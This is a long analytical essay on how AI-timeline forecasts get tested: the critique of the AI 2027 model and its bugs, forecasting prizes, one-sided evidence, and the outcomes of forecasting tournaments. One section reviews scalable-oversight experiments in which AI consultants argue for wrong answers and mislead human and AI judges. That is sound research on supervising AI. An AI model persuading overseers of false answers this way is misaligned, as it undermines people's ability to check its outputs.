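Outsiders can attack a forecast without an invitation if the forecasters publish the model behind it. The best-documented attack is on the timelines model for *AI 2027*, which appeared with the scenario in April 2025. Its makers put the code online and offered money to people who found mistakes. Two months later, a computational physicist who writes as titotal took up the offer. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) examines the equations and the code and concludes that the model is "pretty bad".

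The model forecasts when a leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. This is a narrower achievement than general AI. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

### How the model produces a date

The simpler of the model's two methods extends METR's measurements of time horizons. It starts in 2025 with an AI that completes 80% of tasks that take a skilled human 15 minutes, and assumes that this horizon doubles in about 4.5 months. Each forecaster chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland chose ten years of work and Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half.

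The program calculates how long the doublings will take and adds a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast. It then shortens the total, because better AI should speed up AI research. It repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from the forecasters' ranges, which gives a spread of dates.

The forecasters gave a 45% chance that each doubling of the horizon would take 10% less time than the one before, which would make growth faster than exponential. They gave a 10% chance that doublings would slow down, and assigned most of the remaining probability to a constant doubling time.

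Lifland and his colleagues preferred the second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts when AI matches the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. It estimates how long AI will then take to handle month-long projects with clear instructions and automatic tests. It then adds time for each remaining gap between such projects and real work, such as the greater complexity of a company's software. titotal put the central estimates at about 18 months for reaching month-long projects and 24.5 months for the gaps, before any speed-up from AI.

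The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that, with Lifland's settings, the first method gave a median of August 2027 and the second gave December 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he expected factors the model left out to cause delays. Kokotajlo's was 2028. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year, though both personal medians were later.

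### How the choice of curve moves the date

A working month is about 167 hours, so Jurkovic's threshold is about 250 hours. That is 1,000 times the starting horizon, or about 10 doublings. Lifland's threshold, 20,000 hours, takes about 16.3 doublings. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time before it, n doublings take:

T(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = T(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

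With T = 4.5 and r = 0.9, ten doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.35), or about 29 months. If every doubling took 4.5 months, ten would take 45 months. The table starts in April 2025 and leaves out the delay for cost and the speed-up from AI.

| Growth curve | Reaches 1.5 months of work | Reaches 10 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months, METR's trend since 2019 | February 2031 | October 2034 |
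| Doubles every 4.5 months | January 2029 | May 2031 |
| First doubling 4.5 months, each later one 5% shorter | April 2028 | July 2029 |
| First doubling 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter | September 2027 | May 2028 |

For Lifland's threshold, replacing constant doublings with the 10% rule moves the date by three years, even though the starting point and first doubling stay the same. Yet the original model used exactly 10% rather than a range. Lifland added a range in an update published shortly before the critique.

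### A curve that reaches infinity

As n grows, rⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total can never exceed T/(1 − r). With the model's central values this limit is 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in January 2029. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the limit, so, as titotal pointed out, an AI that could handle only a nanosecond of work would reach an infinite time horizon on the same day. A Reddit user tested this by changing the start from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median of 2035.

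The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. This is a good answer, because if every doubling had always been 10% shorter than the last, going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes would have taken about 160 years. It shows how to use the curve consistently, but gives no reason to choose 10%, or to choose this curve over others.

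One reason the AI Futures Project gives for expecting faster-than-exponential growth is that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. titotal doubts that an infinite horizon is a reasonable idea. Even if it is, the argument shows only that growth must eventually become faster than exponential. That might happen only after the time horizon has passed ten years, too late to affect the forecast, and the AI Futures Project accepts that this is conceivable.

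Another reason is that long projects depend on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes. Once an AI has these skills, moving from one-year to two-year tasks may be easier than moving from one-hour to two-hour tasks. titotal objected that AI learns from examples, and that far more tutorials exist for short tasks than for long ones. To check his intuition, Lifland later estimated how hard various jumps would be before working out what his answers implied. By his estimates, each doubling would be about 7% easier than the last between hours and weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years. The estimates suggest that the 10% rule is too aggressive for short tasks and too cautious for long ones, though he doesn't consider them strong evidence.

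The group withdrew a third argument, about the shrinking delay between finishing a model and releasing it, after titotal showed that the argument, if anything, implied slower progress.

### The fit to past data

Another way to test a growth model is to run it backwards and compare the results with what has already happened. When titotal did this, the model implied that AI research in early 2025 was going about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic himself had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30%. The faster-than-exponential curve also fitted METR's past measurements badly.

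The cause was a bug. The model assumed that AI was already making research 1.1 times as fast and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. Halfway there, the code used the geometric mean of the two numbers:

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

Lifland had meant to average only the gains above normal speed:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

The code therefore greatly overestimated how much AI would speed up research long before the superhuman coder arrived. It also implied that AI had slowed research in the past. Fixing this error made the median forecast date nine months later. The faster-than-exponential curve then fitted the past well, though the AI Futures Project admits this was partly luck, since nobody had run the test before publication.

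Even a good fit would have done little to show which forecast was right, because METR had only 11 data points. When titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters, the curves were almost indistinguishable over the past, but by 2030 one had reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

titotal also drew six curves that somebody could defend by giving plausible reasons to ignore some of the data. They put Jurkovic's threshold in mid-2026, mid-2027, mid-2029, 2031 or never, with two of the six choosing mid-2026. titotal endorsed none of them. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and agreed that the data allow many futures. The disagreement is about what to do next. titotal would stop there, while the group uses judgement to decide which curves deserve more weight.

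### Guesses presented as calculations

The second method was supposed to depend less heavily on one curve. Its documentation showed a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, on which AI would match the best human between early 2026 and early 2027. But titotal read the code and found that it didn't contain the fitted curve, and that the forecasters had typed in their own ranges instead. Jurkovic's ran from August 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland's from September 2025 to January 2031.

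titotal at first accused the group of leaving these ranges out of the documentation, then found them in a table and apologised. The AI Futures Project agreed that it should have explained the adjustment more clearly. Adjusting a fitted curve by judgement is reasonable, especially as this one depended on a guess about the highest possible score. But a reader who thinks a date came from data will trust it more than one who knows that it came from somebody's opinion.

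A widely shared graph showed new AI models landing close to a steep curve, and the scenario's promoters presented this as support for their forecast. But the curve hadn't come from the forecasting model. Lifland had drawn it as a rough illustration, with each doubling meant to be 15% easier than the last, instead of 10%, and the AI Futures Project later found that a bug had also distorted it. The group apologised but argued that the mistake had understated its case, because the model's real central path was lower in 2025 and the new results would have looked even more impressive beside it.

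### What the attack changed

The group paid titotal $500 and another $500 to Peter Johnson, who had also found problems. In its first reply, in June 2025, the group predicted that the critique would not significantly move its overall median. It conceded in a later edit that the critique might.

The full reply came in December. Fixing all the problems the two critics had found, along with a few smaller ones the group had noticed itself, moved the first method's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. This cut the odds by a factor of nearly three, about as much as a fairly strong piece of evidence would, and the critics' work cost $1,000.

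The AI Futures Project kept its main conclusion that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility, which a 30% chance supports. The critique did not persuade it on the central dispute, which was over faster-than-exponential growth, and it decided that it should have given such growth a probability above 45%.

### Is a flawed model better than none?

titotal objected most strongly to people making life decisions on the strength of the model. In physics, they wrote, a model needs strong theoretical reasons or a good match with data before anyone relies on it, and this one had neither. titotal declined to offer a rival forecast and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

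The AI Futures Project answered that nobody can avoid making an implicit forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, would pay now for a career that lasts decades, and ignoring general AI amounts to assuming it is far away. The alternative to a model is intuition, and the group argues that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone".

In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz reviewed the dispute point by point and mostly sided with the group on this question. He agreed with titotal that the model understated its uncertainty, that the nanosecond test exposed a real fault, and that the second method consisted largely of guesses about future technology. But he thought titotal was holding a forecast about people and institutions to the standards of physics. He also noted that titotal refused to forecast but was confident that AI could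 not cause an intelligence explosion through software alone, and gave no argument for this in the critique. Mowshowitz concluded that 2027 was plausible, though his own median was substantially later.

He accepted that the group couldn't defend its model just by showing that it was the least bad one available. A model also has to improve on the judgement people would use without it, and there is little evidence on whether this one did. In mid-2026 Lifland thought his personal median of 2030 looked better than the December 2028 his model had given him, which favours intuition. But his group also calculated then that AI would automate coding in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace. If a superhuman coder arrives around that time, the original model's forecast of August 2027 will turn out closer than either Lifland's intuition or the corrected model. It would still have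 been a poor model, because its accuracy would have come from a bug that happened to cancel out some other error.

The model was more clearly useful as something to criticise. titotal could find a nine-month error because Lifland had written his assumptions down as code, which people can debug, unlike an intuition.

The economist Tyler Cowen concluded instead that claims about AI doom need formal modelling and traditional peer review. Mowshowitz replied that titotal's critique was the peer review, and that it had worked. One of his readers objected that journals review work before publication for a good reason. Almost a million people had visited the *AI 2027* website within weeks, and most of them would never see the corrections. titotal had planned to ignore the model until the scenario reached millions of people. Public criticism like this comes late, and may never come for models that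 influence a few officials or investors without going viral.

### The revisions

The group replaced the model at the end of 2025. The new model forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a somewhat less demanding standard than a superhuman coder, so the two models' dates are not directly comparable.

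| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

The forecasters' views given here come from the group's own publications because newspapers misreported them. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists The Guardian and The Independent among those that made substantial errors. Both compared the old most likely year with a new median, which exaggerates the change. The post also says that they attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although those dates were based on Lifland's settings. The group has since changed the default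 settings.

The forecast dates moved earlier again in spring 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively, mainly because new models had stayed on the faster trend. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Unlike the change in doubling time, which responds to measurements, this one is a judgement about a threshold that nobody can measure, the kind of input titotal had complained about.

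For the second quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project changed its method. It admitted that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for the forecast. Nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people who disagree about the shape of the curve get very different dates. These were two of the main problems in the 2025 dispute.

The group now gives most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. It assumes that the gain above normal speed grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time of the gain at 5 months, and the uplift at which coding is fully automated at 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19:

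5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months

This calculation puts the automated coder in the first half of 2028. The result depends less on the shape of a curve, but the inputs are still uncertain. METR had measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though it thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from an uplift of 1.2, the same calculation gives 33 months. If the gain instead doubles every 3.5 months, as the group inferred from surveys of Anthropic's staff, starting from an uplift of 2 gives 15 months.

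The group also extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be slightly more confident, but the agreement is weak evidence because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They tried to choose them without first looking at the results, but they acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced their choices, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his values.

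In the same update, the group clarified that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Its forecasters had not previously agreed on whether to allow for a government slowdown, so earlier medians may partly reflect answers to different questions. The group also scored the original scenario's predictions and found that AI was progressing at about 70 to 90% of the predicted pace.

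### Prizes for changing a sponsor's mind

Other sponsors have offered far more than $500. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced that it saw a 20% chance of general AI by 2043. It promised $500,000 for an analysis that moved this estimate to 10% or lower, or to 45% or higher, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%.

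People who expected early arrival needed slightly stronger arguments to reach these thresholds. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, so moving it to 10% takes an argument with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 against early arrival, and moving it to 45% takes one of about 3.3 in favour. For the larger prize, the ratios are about 8 against and 12 in favour.

FTX collapsed that November, before the contest closed, and the fund's staff resigned. The contest therefore didn't show whether a sponsor would award a large prize and publicly admit that it had been wrong.

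Open Philanthropy held a similar contest in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes. The two questions were about the chance of general AI by 2043, again, and the chance of a catastrophe if people lost control of it. A panel of Open Philanthropy staff judged the essays by how much they informed the panel's thinking. An essay could win by changing a judge's estimate, clarifying a concept or identifying a crux.

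Six essays won prizes, and one of the two top prizes went to an argument that low interest rates showed financial markets weren't expecting AI to transform the economy soon. The judges didn't endorse everything in the winning essays, so we can't tell from the awards alone whether anyone's probability changed.

In all these cases the sponsor was also the judge. This has one advantage when the goal is to change the sponsor's mind, because only the sponsor can tell whether an essay has succeeded. A foundation about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars based on a forecast also has good reason to want the forecast's mistakes found.

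A sponsor who can't be persuaded never has to pay, and outsiders can't tell such a sponsor from one who received only weak arguments. An unclaimed prize is poor evidence that a forecast is sound. A paid prize is better evidence that a criticism had force, because the sponsor gave up money and some reputation to admit it. But sponsors may find it easier to reward criticisms that don't challenge their main beliefs. The AI Futures Project, for example, paid for bugs that anyone can check in the code but kept its view on the shape of the curve, which can't be verified yet.

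The group also ran a contest for rival scenarios, and titotal entered "Slopworld", a story about mediocre AI. titotal said the story wasn't a forecast, so nobody can score it against *AI 2027*.

Sponsors could make prizes more informative by putting the money in escrow, having outsiders judge whether an alleged error is real, and publishing each judge's probabilities before and after reading the entries. Escrow would also have protected the Future Fund's entrants from FTX's collapse.

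### RAND's proposal for stress tests

Prizes and volunteers leave it to chance which models get tested. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues propose making this testing permanent, so that influential models of AI progress get the kind of scrutiny that climate and economic models get. Testers would attack the main assumptions, show how the results change with the inputs, and compare predictions with outcomes as these come in. Universities, governments and other kinds of institutions would share the work, so that it would continue if one of them lost interest or funding.

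titotal did much of the first two jobs in their spare time. This makes the RAND review's complaint that nobody had systematically looked for coding errors seem a little too strong, but it also supports the proposal. Two critics working for $500 each moved a famous forecast by more than two years, so other influential models that nobody has examined as closely may well have errors of similar size.

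Sarma and colleagues also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Their own review falls a little short of this, because the language models that drafted it under human direction came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose progress it discusses. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, but readers have reason to check the details. For instance, the review describes Kokotajlo's forecast as moving from about 2027 to about 2030, although his median for a superhuman coder was already 2028 when *AI 2027* came out.

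Independent testing will also be hard for the newest forecasting models. The AI Futures Project is not an AI company, but its preferred method relies partly on what Anthropic's employees report about their own productivity. An outside tester could rerun the group's code in an afternoon but would need access to Anthropic to check those reports.

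## How one-sided formats lose counter-evidence

A one-sided format gives the judge or reader the case for only one answer. Many people first meet a forecast this way, in an essay, a scenario or a list of other people's mistakes, without the objections that critics raise when they attack a published model or enter a prize contest. Readers usually know they are hearing only one side, but experiments suggest that they don't allow for it enough.

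In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave 137 students short accounts of six legal disputes. Some students read both sides' arguments and voted for one side. The others read the background and at most one side's arguments, then predicted how many of 20 fully informed voters had favoured the plaintiff. The instructions for each case reminded them that those voters had seen more information than they had.

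Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff. Those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5, and those who read both sides predicted 11.3.

Students also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number. The ranges were narrower after one side's arguments (10.4 votes wide) than after both sides' (11.1). The difference is small, but the one-sided ranges should have been wider, because someone who hasn't heard the other side has more to be unsure about. One-sided predictions were no more accurate than two-sided ones, and those based on the plaintiff's arguments were less accurate. Brenner and colleagues suggest that people feel confident when their information is consistent, as one side's story usually is.

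The background already included every fact in the arguments, so the students had all the information about the case but failed to consider how the other side would use it. A one-sided case about AI can also leave out facts, which could make the bias worse. The bias was strongest when both sides had good arguments of similar strength, as many people would say they do in the dispute over general AI.

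### One adviser or two

AI researchers study a similar problem because people may have to judge answers from AI systems that know more than they do. They compare debate, in which two experts argue for opposing answers, with "consultancy", in which one expert argues for a single answer. They usually pick the consultant's answer at random, so it is wrong half the time.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced this comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges answered hard questions about science fiction stories that only the experts had read, and the experts could quote short passages. The human experts, most of them experienced student debaters, fooled the judge 40% of the time when they argued alone for a wrong answer. Consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did, 5.8% on average compared with 3.5%, but in 52% of the mistaken consultancy judgements,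 the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant who was hiding it.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI models as the experts on the same kind of question. They made some models more persuasive by generating several arguments and choosing the one a judge would probably like best. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone consultant was more persuasive.

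Later experiments used other kinds of questions. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people with firm views on COVID-19, of whom half accepted the scientific consensus and half doubted it. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked about little-known developments in science and technology, and about half of their judges began with a false belief about the topic. The table shows how often judges ended up with the right answer, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

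| Experiment | Experts | Judges | Two debaters | One consultant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | AI | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | AI | 76% | 54% |
| Rahman and colleagues | AI | People | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | AI | People | 58% | 49% |
| Carro and colleagues | AI | AI (Claude Sonnet 4) | 79% | 77% |

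For human judges, debate usually had an advantage of about ten percentage points. The exception in the second row is probably due to GPT-4 being bad at arguing for wrong answers in 2023, since judges still gave the right answer 87% of the time when it argued alone for a wrong one. A more skilled adviser arguing alone would be more likely to mislead judges.

In the COVID-19 experiment, only 49% of judges who started with the right answer kept it after a lone consultant argued for a false one. Judges' confidence had a Brier score of 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than always saying 50%, and 0.231 after debate. But among judges who doubted the scientific consensus, debate's advantage was under five points and could easily have been due to chance.

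The newest results are also less impressive than the headline suggests. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while accuracy fell from 51% to 49% in the consultancy group, but the debate group started lower and had more room to improve. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79% after debate, and it also fell after consultancy. Another AI judge, GPT-5.2, improved from 85% to 90% after debate.

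### When an opponent doesn't help

A consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat, so Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also let the consultant argue for the answer it thought correct, as an essayist would. The consultant chose correctly on 71 to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. AI judges found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong.

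Adding an opponent made the judges much better at rejecting wrong choices but slightly worse at accepting right ones. Because most choices were right, debate did not improve overall accuracy. On questions about a text the judge couldn't see, the lone consultant did better overall.

Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. Debate usually helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. When everyone had the same information, it gave a small advantage or none.

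Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when a critic is useful. One AI solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution. A critic, which was free to agree, then assessed the solution for a weaker AI judge. In three of five model pairs, the judge evaluated solutions better with a critic than without, mainly because it stopped approving wrong ones. In the other two pairs, the judge did not improve.

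In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting mistakes, and the judge checked the criticism instead of just noting the disagreement. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense to look for both conditions when the critic is human, too.

These experiments all use questions with known answers, but nobody arguing about general AI in 2030 knows the answer yet. The story experiments most closely match disputes in which one side has private evidence, such as an AI company's internal data, and an opponent with the same access can reveal what the company leaves out. When both sides work from public benchmarks and trends, the experiments with shared information are a better guide, and they suggest a smaller benefit.

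### How the evidence gets lost

A brief can exclude counter-evidence before the writing starts by fixing the answer in advance, as Team B's largely did. A scenario such as *AI 2027* has to show general AI arriving, so evidence that it will take until 2045 doesn't fit easily into the story. A ministry that asks its staff to explain why AI is overhyped will lose evidence against that view in the same way.

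The choice of participants can also filter out counter-evidence. An organiser may invite people they already know and respect, who often share their view. Others opt out, as Karnofsky feared his best critics would. If ten panelists then agree, their agreement may be due more to how they were selected than to the evidence about AI.

Some questions assume that the forecast event will happen. If a survey asks what governments should do when general AI arrives in 2028, respondents who doubt the date must set that doubt aside to answer, and a hundred detailed replies could be mistaken for a hundred forecasts of that date. Patel's question about why superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036 has the opposite slant, and we can't infer how likely a delay is from the number of answers.

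### An essay and the objections its author answered

In November 2026 Patel published an essay explaining why he now expects superintelligence by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year he had thought it was most of a decade away. He worked on significant parts of the essay with three people, including Thomas Larsen, who had sided with Kokotajlo in the talks with Narayanan and Kapoor.

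He opens with METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up, and adds two other signs that AI is accelerating AI research. The tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 of internal coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led over 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

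All three are relevant, but they come from only two companies and all support the same conclusion. Patel leaves out METR's lower estimate, which included other developers' models. The spending figure measures how much AI the researchers used, which may not match how much faster they made discoveries.

Patel does quote a counterargument from Toby Ord, who wrote that there was "very little evidence" that AI could ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without being able to do either. He adds that AI companies mainly want methods that work, so they need new theory less than mathematicians do.

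This is a good reason to give Ord's point less weight, but not to dismiss it. If AI research sometimes needs a powerful new question, the missing ability could still slow it down. Patel's counterexample is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which a researcher friend of his thinks people could have invented two years earlier. But the transformer is famous because it worked, and one success doesn't show how often clever combinations of existing ideas fail.

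Eleven days later, Patel (2026) answered some of his critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. He discussed their objections with Max Farrens, his general manager, who had helped write the essay. They began with a reader who asked whether Patel had a "real job" in which he used AI every day. Patel agreed that AI was still worse than people at almost everything, but said his argument required only that it become very good at AI research.

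They then took up a much stronger objection from Cindy Wu, who had argued that most of the work of building general AI lies in defining measures that AI can improve on without gaming them. Patel suggested several measures, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. He also cited a study he had helped run, which found that better training data contributed more than better model designs to progress in the first stage of training. Much of the improvement in data came from methods that AI researchers can develop without expertise in another field.

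The study is useful evidence that AI could automate this work. The list of measures is less convincing, because a measure can exist and still be easy to game.

Patel deserves credit for choosing such a hard objection. But the essay's writers also chose which objections to answer, so viewers would have to search the comments themselves to find out whether the reply left out a stronger one.

### An archive with no place for success

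The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website for sceptics, loses evidence because it has no category for predictions that come true. It lists dated forecasts from 1958 onwards and marks each as either "Closed (falsified)" or "Open". Of the 18 predictions made before 2018, 17 are closed and one is open, but the categories guarantee that every settled prediction is recorded as a failure.

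All 18 also expected AI to achieve something. People who wrongly expected AI to fail are missing, although there have been many in recent years, including the forecasters who doubted that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026.

Some verdicts are questionable too. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The archive lists this as false mainly because the number of radiologists in the United States has grown, but Hinton's forecast was about performance, and employment can grow even if AI reads scans better. The archive also includes a statement by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about "one of our goals" for the next five to ten years, though missing a goal is different from making a wrong forecast.

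The archive is a useful record of how confident able people have been when they were wrong, but it can't supply a base rate because it leaves out the cases where they were right.

### What selected evidence is worth

Bayes' rule shows how badly a reader can go wrong by treating selected evidence as a random sample. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that general AI will arrive by 2030. Each piece of evidence has a 60% chance of looking favourable if general AI will arrive by then and a 40% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.5 for a favourable piece and 1/1.5 for an unfavourable one.

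Ten independent pieces exist, and five point each way. They cancel out, so someone who saw them all would stay at 20%. But an enthusiast writes an essay containing only the five favourable ones. A reader who treats them as a random sample calculates:

1/4 × 1.5⁵ ≈ 1.9

These are odds of about 1.9 to 1, or a probability of 65%. A second reader who makes the same mistake with a sceptic's essay about the other five ends up at 3%, even though both essays could be accurate in every detail.

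A more careful reader assumes that the enthusiast would have found five favourable pieces whenever five existed. This reader then learns from the essay only that at least five of the ten pieces are favourable. The chance of that is 83.4% if general AI will arrive by 2030 and 36.7% if it won't, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.3 instead of 7.6. The essay is weaker evidence when the enthusiast had more pieces to choose from.

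| How the reader thinks the writer got the five pieces | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample | 7.6 | 65% |
| Five favourable pieces picked from 10 | 2.3 | 36% |
| Five favourable pieces picked from 20 | 1.05 | 21% |
| Five favourable pieces picked from 50 | 1.00 | 20% |

Writers about AI can choose from hundreds of test results, demonstrations and expert opinions, so either side can almost always find five good ones. In the example, every piece of evidence is equally weak. But a selected piece can still be strong evidence if it would be very unlikely to exist unless the claim were true.

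### In defence of the one-sided case

A neglected view may need a wholehearted advocate before other people can judge it. Weak advocacy loses evidence too. In 46% of the cases where judges in the human debates reached the wrong answer, the debater on the right side had failed to use important evidence. The results on persuasiveness also support strong advocacy, provided that an equally capable opponent answers it.

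Labelling a case as one-sided isn't enough, because the students in Brenner and colleagues' study were clearly warned and were still biased. A reply also has to reach the people who read the original case, and the corrections to the *AI 2027* model probably didn't.

### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to ask readers about the side they haven't heard. In another experiment by Brenner and colleagues, 149 students read only one side of each of two cases. Those who simply made predictions differed by an average of 7.1 votes out of 20 depending on which side they had read. The others first rated whether the missing arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had seen, and their predictions differed by only 2.7 votes, apparently because they hadn't considered the missing side until they were asked. On average, they thought it would be only slightly weaker.

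Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people become overconfident by looking for reasons to support an answer they have already chosen. They therefore had participants list reasons for and against each of two answers before choosing one. Brenner and colleagues had reduced the bias with a brief rating, and thought that the more demanding task of writing out the other side's arguments might reduce it further.

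An organiser can also show readers both cases without letting the advocates respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) calls this "double consultancy" and uses it to separate the value of hearing both sides from the value of rebuttal.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment in which people questioned an AI that was right about 75% of the time. Reading arguments for both answers beforehand made them more accurate when the AI was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, participants checked an AI's answers by searching online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Telling readers to do their own research is therefore not a reliable substitute for giving them an opposing case.

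Rebuttals may matter less than they seem to in a live debate. Elasky and colleagues found no measurable loss when they removed rebuttals, and most of the benefit came from a single independent critique. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round of debate and three. Both studies used AI judges, however, and in a quarter of the debates that human judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either expert could answer the other. Printing one good critique beside an essay on general AI would probably help a lot, and a right of reply would be a reasonable addition.

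Combining judges' votes may also help. When Carro and colleagues grouped their human judges and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate did not raise accuracy further. The researchers calculated the group votes from answers they had already collected, so a separate experiment would be stronger evidence.

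The ways evidence gets lost suggest other remedies, which these experiments didn't test. Writers could say how they searched for evidence and let a critic choose the objections. Surveys could ask for the probability of general AI by 2028 before asking what governments should do about it. The archive would need a category for predictions that came true, and entries for people who said AI would fail at something it went on to do.

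## How the tested forecasts have turned out

By December 2026, dozens of short-run forecasts from these exercises had come due, none of them about the arrival of general AI. Many were about how quickly AI would improve, and most people had expected it to improve more slowly than it did.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers when the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of those 38 were about AI test results, and the table shows the probability each group had given to what happened. Domain experts are people forecasting in their own field.

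| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters more. The experts had given the actual outcomes probabilities 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters had. All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so multiplying the four ratios, which gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, greatly overstates the evidence. If the results amount to a single test, the ratio is nearer 2.8 to 1, the geometric mean of the four.

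Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Experts had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters had expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts had also forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million. The machines captured 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. Their better record on AI may therefore owe as much to general optimism about technology as to knowledge of the field.

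The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming nothing will change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions suited these rules because they concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Anyone who assumed no change in AI benchmarks, however, would have been badly wrong. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

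### The expert panel

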